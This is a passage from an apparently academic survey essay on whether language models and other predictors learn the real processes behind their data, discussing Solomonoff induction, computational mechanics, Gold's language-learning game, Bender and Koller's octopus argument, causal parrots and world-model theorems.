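Breiman did without equations for how nature produces data, but in his theory he still assumed that data are independent draws from an unknown distribution. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti had rejected such distributions long before. He held that a probability is a person's degree of belief, revealed by the bets that person would accept, and he wrote that probability does not exist.

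De Finetti could also explain why a true chance seems to exist. Suppose a person is going to see a series of coin tosses that could continue without end, and thinks the order of the results doesn't matter, so that any two sequences of the same length with the same number of heads are equally probable. De Finetti proved that this person will bet exactly like someone who believes in a fixed chance of heads and is unsure of its value. For example, if that uncertainty is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then after seven heads in ten tosses both people will give the next head a probability of 8/12.

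The information theorist Jorma Rissanen's description-length approach, introduced in 1978, also does without a true distribution. The best model is the one that allows the shortest complete description of the data, counting the bits needed to describe the model itself. Under a fair-coin model, recording 100 coin tosses takes 100 bits. If 70 of them are heads, a code based on a 70% probability takes about 88 bits, plus about 3 to state the probability, so the biased-coin model gives the shorter description, at about 91 bits. If 52 are heads, a biased-coin model fitted in the same way takes about 103 bits, so the fair-coin model is better. The comparison uses only the lengths and doesn't require claiming that either model produced the tosses.

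Höltgen and Williamson (2026), in *The Costs of Pretending That There Are Data-Generating Probability Distributions*, reject the assumption in machine learning that data come from a true probability distribution. They accept that such a distribution can be a useful idealization for gambling devices, but argue that it should not be assumed, even as an idealization, for data about people.

Höltgen and Williamson first consider the suggestion that the true distribution is just the set of frequencies in the whole population. These frequencies depend on which population an investigator has in mind. They trained models to predict incomes in the four largest American states, using either one year of census data or four. The two versions were about equally accurate, but for around 10% of people their predictions differed by at least 10%. It is therefore hard to see which period the true distribution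 would cover.

Narrow categories make the problem worse. Suppose that among millions of borrowers, only three have a certain very favourable combination of income and other attributes, and two of them happen to default. Their default rate is 2/3, but no sensible lender would treat this as the risk for such people or want a model to learn it. With enough attributes, each category contains a single person. The lender wants patterns that work well on average, and Höltgen and Williamson think the goal of learning is to find such patterns, not to approximate true probabilities.

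One objection to this view is that machine learning works, and its theory explains this success by assuming that the training data and new data come from one distribution. Höltgen and Williamson answer with a version of the theory that only counts the ways a finite group can be divided. If 10 of 20 borrowers default, there are 184,756 ways to choose 10 of the 20 for training, and in 82% of them the training group contains four, five or six defaulters. Most ways of dividing a finite group produce similar halves, and proving this requires only arithmetic.

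Their theorem extends this to learned rules. An investigator takes l people from a finite population for training and leaves at least as many others. The rules under consideration have a complexity h, the largest number of points that they can sort into two classes in every possible way (h is 3 for straight lines that divide a plane). The theorem covers every rule at once, including whichever one the training selects. The share of possible draws in which some rule's error rate on the training group differs from its error rate on the others by more than ε is less than

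9 × (2l)^h / h! × exp(−ε²l/4)

With h = 3, ε = 0.1 and 20,000 people in the training group, this comes to fewer than two draws in a hundred million. The formula does not include a true distribution or any probabilities.

The theorem strengthens their position because it removes the argument that learning would be inexplicable without a true distribution. But it only describes the great majority of possible draws, so a lender who applies it to an actual training group must assume that this group is not one of the exceptions. Past borrowers are not a random selection from all borrowers past and future, and a recession could make them very unrepresentative. Höltgen and Williamson recognize that any guarantee about predictions needs assumptions about the future. Their framework makes the assumption easier to see and question, but an investigator still has to make it.

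They also think belief in true probabilities does harm. The Austrian employment service used a model to help allocate job training, and defended it by claiming that its predictions followed people's "real chances" as far as possible. If such chances exist, a lower average error suggests that the model is getting closer to them, and the choices made in building it matter less. If they don't, the service has to justify its choice of data, categories and objective directly.

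The argument applies less clearly to language models. Höltgen and Williamson note that many languages may be stable enough that assuming a true distribution is harmless, although they expect related problems with dialects, for instance.

### A real process without a true distribution

Someone who denies that there is a true distribution can still believe in a real process. In roulette, a gambler who knows nothing about the present spin gives each pocket the same probability. Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a small device that timed the ball and the wheel, which let them give some pockets a higher probability than others. The ball followed the same mechanics whether or not anyone timed it, but it is far from obvious that either set of probabilities was the true one.

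Höltgen and Williamson object to treating a distribution as the source of the data, because in their view people construct distributions from data. They do not dispute that a borrower's default has causes or that the bank has some way of recording it.

Distribution match, the weakest of the four senses of having learned the mechanism, is therefore the most vulnerable to this argument. It requires a distribution to match, and if that distribution depends on which people or texts an investigator decides to count, so does the match. Claims about interventions can be true even without such a distribution. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 patients recover after taking a drug and that only 200 of the same patients would have recovered without it. The drug then raised the number of recoveries by 100, even if none of the patients had a true probability of recovery. Nobody can observe the same patients both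 with and without the drug, so an investigator still needs an experiment, or assumptions about the process, to find that number.

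## The view that very good prediction requires modelling the process

Cox thought that predictions about changed conditions need some understanding of the process. Several prominent AI researchers go further and argue that very good predictions need it even when conditions stay the same. On this view, a language model whose loss keeps falling must eventually model whatever produced the text.

### Predicting what a physicist will say

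In a 2023 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, that next-token prediction might let a model match people but never surpass them. Sutskever replied that a model can predict tokens well only if it understands "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". He accepted that this was statistics, but said that compressing the statistics requires understanding what in the world creates them. Text comes from people with thoughts, feelings and ideas, and he believed a model could deduce these from next-token prediction and then guess how a person wiser than anyone in the data would behave.

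Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that advanced AI threatens human survival, give a more specific example in *Aren’t AIs just predicting the next token?*, an online companion to their 2025 book. They consider a transcript, somewhere on the internet, in which a student asks a physics professor a question and the professor thinks in silence before answering. To predict the answer, a model has to predict how the professor will understand the question, what the professor knows, and how that knowledge will shape the answer. If the answer is new, memorized text won't help. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a model able to predict such an answer must be able to reason about physics at least as well as the professor.

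The strength of this argument depends on how good the prediction has to be. A model that has learned no physics can predict that the professor will answer in English, reuse the student's terms and finish each sentence grammatically. A model needs physics only to predict the few tokens that carry the content of the answer, so the argument applies fully only to a model that predicts those tokens well.

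Yudkowsky's blog post *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) argues that predicting data can be harder than producing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. Whoever wrote the page only had to choose two primes and multiply them. A model that reads the product first has to factor it, which is much harder, so a perfect copy of the writer's procedure would not be enough to predict the page. If the primes have ten digits each, a model that can't factor loses roughly 28 bits on the first prime, and can then find the second by division. If the primes had come first, the model would only have needed to multiply them. The skill a predictor needs therefore depends on how the data were recorded as well as on how they arose.

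Yudkowsky makes the same point about human error. People make mistakes without trying, but a model has to predict which mistakes they will make. He concludes that the training task is harder than being a human, and that it would be surprising if GPTs, the family of models behind ChatGPT, ended up thinking as humans do.

In the comments, one reader pointed out that the title describes what GPTs are, while the argument concerns only the task their developers train them on. Another objected that Yudkowsky was comparing near-perfect prediction of text with ordinary human performance, and that predicting the signals from one's own retina almost perfectly would also be beyond any human. These objections don't refute the claim that the training objective keeps rewarding improvement after a model reaches human level. That claim is a good reply to the view that learning from human text must cap a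 model at human ability, but it doesn't establish how far any actual model gets. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* argues that at the level where an AI is a next-token predictor, a person is a predictor of the next piece of sense data, and that we can't infer from this what either is at other levels.

### What an ideal predictor would achieve

Behind these informal arguments is a body of mathematics about predictors that consider many possible processes at once. Suppose a predictor has a list of candidate processes and gives each one, ν, a starting weight w(ν), with weights that add up to 1. The probability it assigns to a sequence x is the weighted average

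ξ(x) = Σ w(ν) × ν(x)

If the true process μ is on the list, the average can't be smaller than μ's own contribution, so ξ(x) ≥ w(μ) × μ(x). Taking negative logarithms of both sides gives

loss of ξ on x ≤ loss of μ on x + log₂(1/w(μ))

The last term doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. If the predictor initially gave the true process a weight of one in a thousand, its total loss is at most about 10 bits higher than if it had known the true process, even over a million tokens. As the data accumulate, the predictor gives less and less weight to candidates that predicted badly.

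The American mathematician Ray Solomonoff put every computable process on the list and gave each a weight of about 2 to the power −K(μ), where K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest computer program for the process. Simple processes therefore start with more weight than complicated ones. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) states the bound he published in 1978. Add up the squared differences between the predictor's probabilities and the true ones over an endless sequence, and the expected total is less than

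K(μ) × ln 2 + a constant

For a process with a 1,000-bit program, that is about 693 plus the constant. Because the total error over infinitely many predictions is finite, the errors must shrink toward zero.

Nobody can run this predictor, because no computer can calculate the weighted average exactly. The constant also depends on the programming language used to measure K. If each text used to train a language model were generated by a process drawn at random, the model with the lowest possible average loss would make the same predictions as the weighted average over those processes. Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, say this may explain why language models adapt so readily to whatever text they are given.

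In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a similar result that does not involve computer programs. Their theorem requires the predictor to give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the true process, including events that concern the whole infinite sequence. The predictor's forecasts of the entire future then merge with the true ones, meaning that the largest difference between their probabilities for any event goes to zero.

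QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, simulates two forecasters watching a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. One first expects heads on 11% of tosses and the other on 89%. After 600 tosses, their probabilities for the next toss differ by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts of the whole future still differ by 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1, down from 0.99, because a slight disagreement about the coin's bias affects every later toss. The theorem's condition is too strict to cover this coin. Both forecasters spread their beliefs smoothly over all possible biases, so they give zero probability to a long-run frequency of exactly 65%, and a different theorem is needed to prove that they will agree.

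Vovk (2023), in *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction*, proves a version that someone who shares de Finetti's doubts about true distributions can accept. Vovk constructs a strategy for betting against two forecasters at the odds they announce, which wins unlimited play money from at least one of them unless their forecasts converge. The statistician Philip Dawid had called an earlier result of this type "Jeffreys's Law", after a remark by the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys. Jeffreys wrote that once a law has fitted a large body of data without systematic discrepancy, further inferences from it approach certainty "whether the law is true or not".

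Suppose a predictor gives the observationally equivalent processes A and B a weight of one half each. No data will change those weights, so the predictor never learns which variable affects the other, even though its predictions are perfect from the first pair. *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation* (2009) proves more generally that merging needs no assumption that the data could identify the process. The result also holds for a learner that follows Rissanen and always predicts with the single candidate that has the shortest total description. Given A and B, such a learner would choose whichever was shorter to write down.

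### Causal states

These theorems don't establish that a predictor must keep track of anything resembling the process, because it could satisfy them by any means. Computational mechanics, a theory that the physicist James Crutchfield and others developed from the late 1980s, comes closer to establishing this. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together all pasts that give the same probabilities for every possible future, and call each group a causal state.

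Suppose a machine repeatedly tosses a fair coin, writing 0 for heads and 11 for tails. To predict the next symbol, an observer who sees the symbols one at a time needs to know whether the machine has finished a toss or is halfway through a pair of 1s. After a finished toss, 0 and 1 are equally likely, while halfway through a pair the next symbol must be 1. The process therefore has two causal states, which the observer can tell apart by counting the 1s since the last 0. The count is even after a finished toss and odd halfway through a pair. By remembering only whether the count is even or odd, the observer can achieve the lowest possible average loss, two-thirds of a bit per symbol.

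Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that every optimal predictor has to make these distinctions. Any predictor can be described as sorting pasts into groups and giving one forecast for each group. If a group mixes pasts from two causal states, its forecast blends two different distributions and is more uncertain than it needs to be. An optimal predictor can therefore split causal states but can't merge them, except for pasts with probability zero. The optimal predictor whose groups are exactly the causal states retains less information about the past than any other optimal predictor.

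This is the best theoretical support for the view that very good prediction requires modelling the process, but the states it concerns are those of an ideal observer, and the process itself may have quite different ones. When process A draws X once, hides it, and produces a series of Y values, X stays fixed throughout, while the observer's state includes an estimate of X that changes with every value. If A or B instead produces independent pairs, the past doesn't help to predict the next pair, so each process has a single causal state, which doesn't show whether X causes Y or Y causes X. Shalizi and Crutchfield say they use "causal" in an extremely weak sense, in which one kind of event regularly follows another. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened otherwise only when the system is fully observed, and that with hidden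 variables they are only the states that predict best.

The proof does not require the predictor to contain a compact representation. An enormous lookup table with a separate row for every past also satisfies it, because each row falls within one causal state. Researchers have found representations of causal states inside small trained networks, but this is an experimental finding that does not follow from the theorem. The proof also assumes that the process's statistics don't change over time and that the predictor is exactly optimal, which no trained model is.

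### What a nearly perfect loss can hide

How much a model can miss while remaining almost optimal is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose some piece of knowledge would raise a model's probability for the right token from 1/64 to 1/2. That saves 5 bits. If it matters for one token in a million, it lowers the average loss by

5 ÷ 1,000,000 = 0.000005 bits per token

If the best possible loss were 2 bits per token, a model without this knowledge could reach 2.000005. Nobody knows the entropy of real text precisely enough to recognize that difference as a sign of missing knowledge. But the missing knowledge would be obvious to someone who asked the one question in a million that depends on it.

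The same is true of causal states. Suppose a model of the coin-tossing machine uses only the last 40 symbols. It predicts as well as possible whenever they include a 0. If all 40 are 1s, it can't determine whether the machine is halfway through a pair, and its expected loss is about a quarter of a bit above the minimum. This happens about once in a million symbols, so the model's overall average loss is only 0.00000024 bits above the minimum. The model has no general rule for long runs of 1s, but an average-loss test would hardly distinguish it from one that does. Networks can likewise choose legal moves in a board game almost perfectly without tracking the board correctly.

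Li and Teng show that a predictor that only approximates the ideal one can score very well on average and still perform terribly in rare cases. Suppose a process with a weight of about one in a million begins with an opening that almost nothing else produces, and the next 10,000 binary symbols then follow a fixed rule. A model that treats those symbols as coin tosses loses 10,000 bits more than necessary each time, but this adds only about 0.01 bits per sequence when averaged over all sequences. The ideal predictor would lose at most about 20 bits on the same sequence. In general, if a model's average loss exceeds the ideal by η, its extra error on a process of weight w can be as large as about η/w, while its extra error averaged over all processes stays proportional to η.

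People who hold that prediction forces understanding can reply, with good reason, that more training data makes rarer distinctions worth learning. Knowledge that saves 5 bits on one token in a million would save 5 million bits over a trillion training tokens. By Rissanen's standard, it would be worth including if a model could store it in fewer than 5 million bits. Over a million tokens it would save only 5 bits, and hardly any rule can be stored in so few. A general rule may also be useful much more often than any one fact. Arithmetic, for example, helps predict the text of receipts, recipes and physics papers. Once a model has learned the common patterns, further improvements have to come from rarer ones, and some of these may depend on real features of the process that generated the data.

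The reply is convincing about what training for a lower loss rewards, but it gives no threshold at which a model must have learned a given mechanism. A reward this small may also have little effect on training while larger improvements are available. Developers can help by making rare cases more common in the training data. Li and Teng prove that if no kind of task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the error from imperfect training grows at most in proportion to C. They see this as a reason to add targeted or artificial examples of important but rare tasks.

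### Identifying a language and generating from it

Producing valid text can also be much easier than identifying the source of the examples. In 1967 the computer scientist Mark Gold described a game between an adversary and a learner. A language in this game is a set of strings. The adversary secretly picks one language from an infinite list known to both, then presents its strings one by one, in any order, so that every string eventually appears. After each string, the learner guesses which language it is. The learner succeeds if, after some point, all its guesses are right. Nobody tells it whether a guess was correct, and it never sees strings labelled as outside the language.

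Gold proved that no learner can succeed for many simple families of languages, including the regular languages, which machines with a fixed number of states can recognize. In 1980, Dana Angluin worked out exactly which families allow success, and they are few. *Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) gives a short proof that uses sets of whole numbers in place of sentences. The list contains every evenly spaced sequence of integers that runs upward from a starting point or extends in both directions. The adversary behaves as if the language were all the integers from −1 upward until the learner guesses this, as it eventually must to succeed on that language. The adversary then reveals −2 and behaves as if the language started there until the learner guesses that, and this repeats forever. Every integer eventually appears, so the language was all the integers,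 but the learner has guessed wrong infinitely often.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan then changed the task so that the learner has to produce new strings from the language rather than name it. With the integer sequences, this is easy after two examples. Any evenly spaced sequence that contains 7 and 10 and continues upward also contains 13, 16, 19 and so on, so the learner can produce these without finding out which sequence it is. They proved that some algorithm can do the same for every countable list of infinite languages, meaning any list whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on.

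At each step, the algorithm considers more of the list and discards languages that the examples have ruled out. Among the remaining languages, it looks for those that lie entirely inside every remaining language earlier on the list, and it generates from the last of these. If a language listed before the true one lacks any of the true language's strings, the adversary eventually presents such a string and the algorithm discards that language. Once all such languages are gone, the true language meets the condition, and any later language that meets it lies inside the true one. From then on, the algorithm's new strings are all valid, although it never identifies the true language.

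Both results assume that the true language is on the list, that the examples contain no errors and that the learner can wait as long as necessary. They also ignore how often each string occurs. Real text contains errors, but its string frequencies make identification easier. Suppose there are only two candidates, the language of all strings and the language of even-length strings. In Gold's game, no fixed number of even-length examples would rule out the first, because the adversary may present odd-length strings later. If the examples were random draws from a source in which half the strings had odd length, the chance of seeing 40 even-length strings in a row would be about one in a trillion. A learner that succeeded in Gold's game would still know only which strings are possible, and not which grammar produced them, because different grammars can produce the same set.

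The generation result is strong evidence that valid output doesn't show a system has identified its source. It is weaker evidence against Sutskever's claim, which was about prediction. The algorithm may end up generating only a small part of the language, which Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare to a known failure in which generative models produce too little variety. A predictor is penalized for such omissions, because its loss is infinite if it gives a real sentence a probability of zero and the sentence occurs.

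*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) proves that, for most families of languages, a broad class of generators, including those that work by next-token prediction, cannot have both validity and breadth. They must either produce some invalid strings or leave out some valid ones. In 2025 Moses Charikar, Chirag Pabbaraju and Ambuj Tewari let the learner in Gold's game make k guesses at a time and succeed if one of them is right. They found that this works only for families that split into k parts, each of which a learner could identify with single guesses. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that deciding whether a generator's outputs are all valid is as hard as identification for a system that learns from correct examples alone. The task becomes possible for every countable list of languages if people also give the system examples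 labelled as wrong.

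## The view that text cannot reveal the process behind it

The strings in Gold's game are not about anything, but people write real text to tell each other about the world. Some researchers think that a system trained only on text cannot learn what the text is about, even if it predicts the text extremely well.

### What produces a text

Before deciding whether a model has learned the process behind a text, one has to say which process that is. The state of the world affects what people write, but so do their beliefs and aims, and so does their judgement of what is worth writing down. Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, write the probability of a text z as an average over everything its writer might believe:

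p(z) = Σ p(w) × p(z | w)

Here w is a complete set of beliefs, which may be false. If half the people who write about a subject are mistaken, a perfect model of their writing reproduces the mistake as often as they make it.

Writers' choices about what to mention can distort the record even when everything written is true. Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, a paper on natural language understanding, mention four-legged dogs as a case where the distribution of words may not match the distribution of things. As an invented example, suppose one dog in a thousand has three legs, and writers mention the number of legs one time in ten for a three-legged dog but one time in ten thousand for a four-legged dog. Among a million dogs that people write about, about 100 are then described as three-legged and about 100 as four-legged. A model that matched this text perfectly would be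 right about what people write, but anyone who read its probabilities as facts about dogs would conclude that half of them have three legs. The same text may also include a statement in a biology book that dogs normally have four legs, so the correct information can be there in another form.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller distinguish the form of language, its visible or audible marks, from its meaning, which they define as the relation between those marks and what a speaker intends to communicate. This intent usually concerns something outside language, such as a window the speaker wants somebody to open. Bender and Koller argue that a system trained only to predict form cannot in principle learn meaning, however much text it is given.

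In Bender and Koller's thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by telegraph. A highly intelligent octopus, very good at statistics, taps the underwater cable. It has never seen the islands and starts with no English, but it learns to predict B's replies. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, the octopus can't build one, because it doesn't know which objects "coconut" and "rope" refer to, but it still passes for B by sending a compliment B often used. Then a bear chases A, who has only some sticks and begs for help making a weapon. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because the task requires connecting words to real objects.

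They make the same argument about computer code. Suppose a model trains only on the text of all the well-formed Java programs on GitHub. They think it is absurd to expect such a model to work out a program's output, since nothing in its data shows what running a program does.

The argument combines a claim about reference with a prediction about behaviour, and the prediction has not held up well. When Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks. They also routinely handle new requests, whereas Bender and Koller expected that a system without meaning would have to memorize infinitely many replies, because people always have new things to say.

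The claim about reference is much harder to test. Bender and Koller discuss translation systems that learn from separate texts in two languages, without any translated examples. They write that if these systems became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but it might instead show that accurate translation doesn't require meaning. One could give the same reply to any success at a task that uses only text, which makes the claim hard to refute but also means it predicts very little about what a model will be able to do.

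Bender and Koller partly concede a weakness in their Java example. Code on GitHub includes unit tests, in which programmers write down the output a function should give for a particular input, so some text records the results of a process alongside a description of it. Bender and Koller answer that a learner could use these tests only if its developers had equipped it to recognize and interpret them. But a next-token predictor doesn't need this. If a test states that the square of 7 should be 49, the model gets a lower loss by predicting "49", and over many tests a general way of working out the results would lower the loss further.

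### Causal parrots

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) makes a related argument about causes. Countries that eat more chocolate have more Nobel laureates per head, with a correlation of about 0.79, and wealth presumably explains both. The paper's simplified version uses three fair coins. Chocolate consumption is high if the first and second coins land heads, and the number of laureates is high if the first and third do, so the first coin represents wealth. Half of the countries with high chocolate consumption have many laureates, but if a government made everybody eat more chocolate, the probability of many laureates would stay at one in four.

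Records of chocolate consumption and Nobel laureates alone can't rule out a direct effect, but a writer can state that wealth drives both. A model trained on that statement can answer whether eating more chocolate would produce more laureates without having learned anything from the records. Zečević and colleagues call this a loophole in a theorem that limits what observational data can establish about causes. They conjecture that language models answer causal questions correctly only when the training text contains the causal fact and repeating it minimizes the training error. On this view, a model answers correctly about altitude and temperature because people have already measured the relation and written about it.

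Proving the conjecture would require finding the relevant facts in the training data and showing that they are the best answers by the training objective. Zečević and colleagues consider both steps infeasible or extremely difficult, so their experiments test only how well models answer. In one set of 20 questions, they described chains such as "A causes B and B causes C" and asked whether one variable caused another. GPT-3 got 45% right and GPT-4 got all of them right. The researchers speculate that GPT-4 may have trained on the questions, which were already online. When they asked GPT-3 about pairs of real variables in five different wordings, the causal diagram implied by its answers changed considerably with the wording, as it might if the model were recalling phrases.

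Another of their tests is harder to explain as repetition. They described causal chains between made-up things called "Quab", "Blaong" and "Wahrg", and GPT-4 answered all six questions correctly. Because the things were made up, no encyclopaedia could have supplied the answers. A defender of the conjecture could plausibly reply that the model had found the general rule about causal chains in text that people had written. But applying a general rule to new cases is more than reciting facts.

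Zečević and colleagues also accept that a model counts as causal with respect to a question if it gives the right answer about an intervention, wherever it got that answer. By that standard, a model can qualify on any question that people have already settled in writing by repeating what they wrote. The parrot argument therefore matters most for questions nobody has answered, where a model needs either the relevant mechanism or a way to discover it.

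### How thin a record language is

Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist until November 2025, objects that text leaves out most of what people learn about the physical world. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, LeCun compared the quantities involved. A large language model of the time trained on about 10 trillion tokens, or 20 trillion bytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly 20 million bytes a second:

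16,000 × 3,600 × 20,000,000 ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bytes

This is more than fifty times as much data as the model had, and it comes from sight alone.

The comparison counts bytes, which is a poor measure of what data reveal about a process. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives 72 billion bytes and learns very little, while a physics textbook of a million bytes summarizes centuries of experiments. LeCun replies that repetition in sensory data helps a system learn, because it learns from predictable patterns. This is a reasonable point about how children learn physics, but it doesn't show that text lacks the same knowledge.

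A better argument is that people don't write down what everybody can see. In a 2022 interview with Fridman, LeCun gave the example that an object on a table moves with the table when someone pushes it. He believed that no text explains this and that no model trained only on text would learn it. Language models soon answered such questions correctly. In the tests by Zečević and colleagues, GPT-3 gave plausible answers to 22 of 36 questions about things such as rolling balls and seesaws, and GPT-4 to 33. Apparently stories, accident reports and other text contain enough indirect evidence about pushing tables to make up for the missing explanation.

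The objection is much more convincing for skills that people can't put into words. Cookbook authors tell readers to fold in egg whites gently, but they don't record the forces in a cook's wrist. A 2026 article in Mint quotes the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who calls language models "wordsmiths in the dark" and compares them to a student who has only read about a foreign country. LeCun now runs a start-up developing a system to predict the consequences of actions without picturing every detail. According to the article, he wants it to cover legal documents and personnel systems as well as physical spaces, so his aim is broader than adding cameras to a language model.

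### Reading entailment off probabilities

Merrill and colleagues answer Bender and Koller with a proof that the probabilities of texts can reveal entailment, a relation between their meanings. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true. For example, "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat", but not vice versa.

They begin with a very simple speaker, who chooses at random among the sentences she believes. For such speakers, x entails y exactly when a text that consists of x followed by y is as probable as x said twice:

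p(xy) = p(xx)

Suppose speakers are equally likely to believe that John has no cats, one cat or two, and can use only the sentences "John has no cat", "John has a cat" and "John has two cats", with the last two meaning at least that many. Each speaker says two sentences. Only someone who believes John has two cats says "two cats", and that person chooses at random between two true sentences each time. The probability of "two cats, two cats" is therefore 1/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The probability of "two cats, a cat" is the same, so by the test "two cats" entails "a cat". But "a cat, a cat" has a probability of 1/3 × (1 + 1/4) = 5/12, while "a cat, two cats" has a probability of only 1/12, so the test correctly finds that "a cat" does not entail "two cats". Someone who knows no English could run this test by counting how often each pair of sentences occurs.

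Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The main theorem is about speakers who follow principles that the philosopher Paul Grice described, giving as much information as they can while keeping the effort low. If $ marks the end of a text, then x entails y exactly when

p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

If x entails y, then y gives the listener no new information after x, just as repeating y gives none after y. The equation tests for this while cancelling out differences in how much effort sentences take. The proof assumes that the model's probabilities are exactly right and that the listener absorbs every sentence completely, so speakers never gain anything by being redundant.

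Merrill and colleagues doubted that actual models would pass the test. Estimating the probabilities by counting would require a corpus of about 10 billion sentences to compare four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to compare ten-word sentences, roughly ten million times GPT-3's training data. A trained model can estimate the probabilities of sentences it has never seen, but the test uses the probability of saying y twice in a row. Such repetition is so rare that a model can get its probability badly wrong with almost no effect on its average loss.

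Two years later, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (Merrill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tried the test on language models from GPT-2 to Llama 2, using pairs of sentences that people had labelled. The score predicted entailment well above chance, and models that predicted text better generally predicted entailment better too. But on all the broad collections of sentences, the relationship ran in the opposite direction from the theory, with entailed sentences tending to be more probable than the theory allows. The original direction worked better only for a few constructions, such as sentences with "and" and "or".

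The likely reason is that people often say redundant things. In samples of books, news, reviews and other writing, the share of sentences that followed from the five before them ranged from about one in 400 to one in 50. By a cautious estimate, speakers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one in 20,000. Some of the redundant sentences in the samples repeated a point for emphasis, and others summed up or drew a conclusion. One restaurant reviewer, for example, listed the faults of the oysters and then reported being disappointed in them. The 2024 paper also notes a correction to the theorem, because the uncorrected version can wrongly count sentences that almost contradict each other as cases of entailment.

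The theorem's model of speakers is wrong, but the broader claim that text probabilities carry information about meaning still stands. However, the investigators needed labels from people who understood the sentences to discover that the test ran backwards. Someone with only the probabilities and a mistaken theory of how people write would have read the relation the wrong way round. The result also concerns only relations between sentences, so an octopus that had worked out every entailment in English might still be unable to pick out a coconut.

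### Authors, differences and experiments

Jacob Andreas, in *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), argues that predicting text involves inferring the state of whoever wrote it. Suppose half the writers on a forum are astronomers and half are astrologers. An astrologer opens a post with a warning about Mercury one time in a hundred, and an astronomer one time in ten thousand. After such an opening, the probability that the writer is an astrologer is

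0.01 / (0.01 + 0.0001) ≈ 99%

The best prediction of the next sentence gives the habits of astrologers a weight of 99%, just as an ideal predictor weights candidate processes. Andreas holds that language models can represent an author's likely beliefs and goals, and that these representations guide the text the models generate. A model can do this without having one consistent set of beliefs itself.

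This account builds on the sceptics' point that text comes from people rather than directly from the world. It also explains why a model may continue a false opening with more falsehoods, since it is predicting what a mistaken author would write. Information about the world reaches the model through what authors believe, and is more reliable where they had good evidence. As with causal states, though, only an experiment can show whether a network represents the author.

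Pietsch (2026), in *Words as Difference Makers*, goes further, arguing that language models determine causal structure in text. The argument relies on the method of difference, which the philosopher John Stuart Mill made famous. For example, someone in an unfamiliar room can flip one light switch at a time. If a lamp changes while everything else stays the same, that switch is relevant to the lamp. Pietsch treats the earlier tokens in a text as the switches and the next token as the lamp. In a sentence about translating the English word "dog" into German, both "dog" and "German" make a difference to whether "Hund" comes next. Training on very varied text, with duplicates removed, provides the variation the method needs.

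This is a plausible account of how a model learns which words affect its predictions, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that the model learns causes in the world. In process B, observing a different X changes the best prediction of Y, although setting X has no effect on Y. The method of difference avoids mistaking such a predictor for a cause only if all other relevant circumstances stay fixed, and nobody holds them fixed when people write. Pietsch claims that the structure in text represents relationships in the world if developers choose the training texts adequately. The argument depends mostly on that condition, and Pietsch admits that one can judge whether the data were sufficient only afterwards, from the model's answers.

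In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Andrew Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert who first experimented on a set of variables and then used the results to reach a goal. The agents never experimented during training, but when they could act for themselves, they discovered and used causal links that never occurred in the training data. Language models did something similar after reading a few examples of experiments with explanations.

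A system can therefore learn how to find a mechanism even if the data it learns from don't reveal that mechanism. If it had learned from written accounts of other experiments to set one variable and watch the other, it could usually tell process A from process B by setting X to 2 ten times. The average Y would be about 1.2 under one process and about 0 under the other, with a standard error of roughly 0.3 in both cases. This is a strong reply to the claim that text can't lead to new causal knowledge, but it works only if the system can act.

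### Models that also see and act

Bender and Koller confined their argument to systems that train on form alone, and accepted that pictures or records of interaction could provide some of what is missing. The leading models of 2026 also train on images, many of them paired with words, and by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task and training makes successful actions more probable. When the task is to write a program, a computer runs the program and the model receives the result, which the Java example left out. The impossibility argument therefore now applies at most to what a model could get from the text-only part of its training. Images alone don't solve the causal problem, because photographs are also passive records that somebody selected, whereas acting supplies interventions.

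Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* that a sufficiently capable agent must have learned how its environment responds to its actions. They define a world model as an approximation of the environment's transition probabilities, each of which is the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state.

The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states, at least two actions and probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can see the current state, can get from any state to any other, and doesn't choose its actions at random. People can give it goals that consist of up to n steps in order, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable. Someone who observes only its choices can then estimate each P with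 an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the largest possible error is about 0.07 for goals of 101 steps and 0.007 for goals of 10,001 steps.

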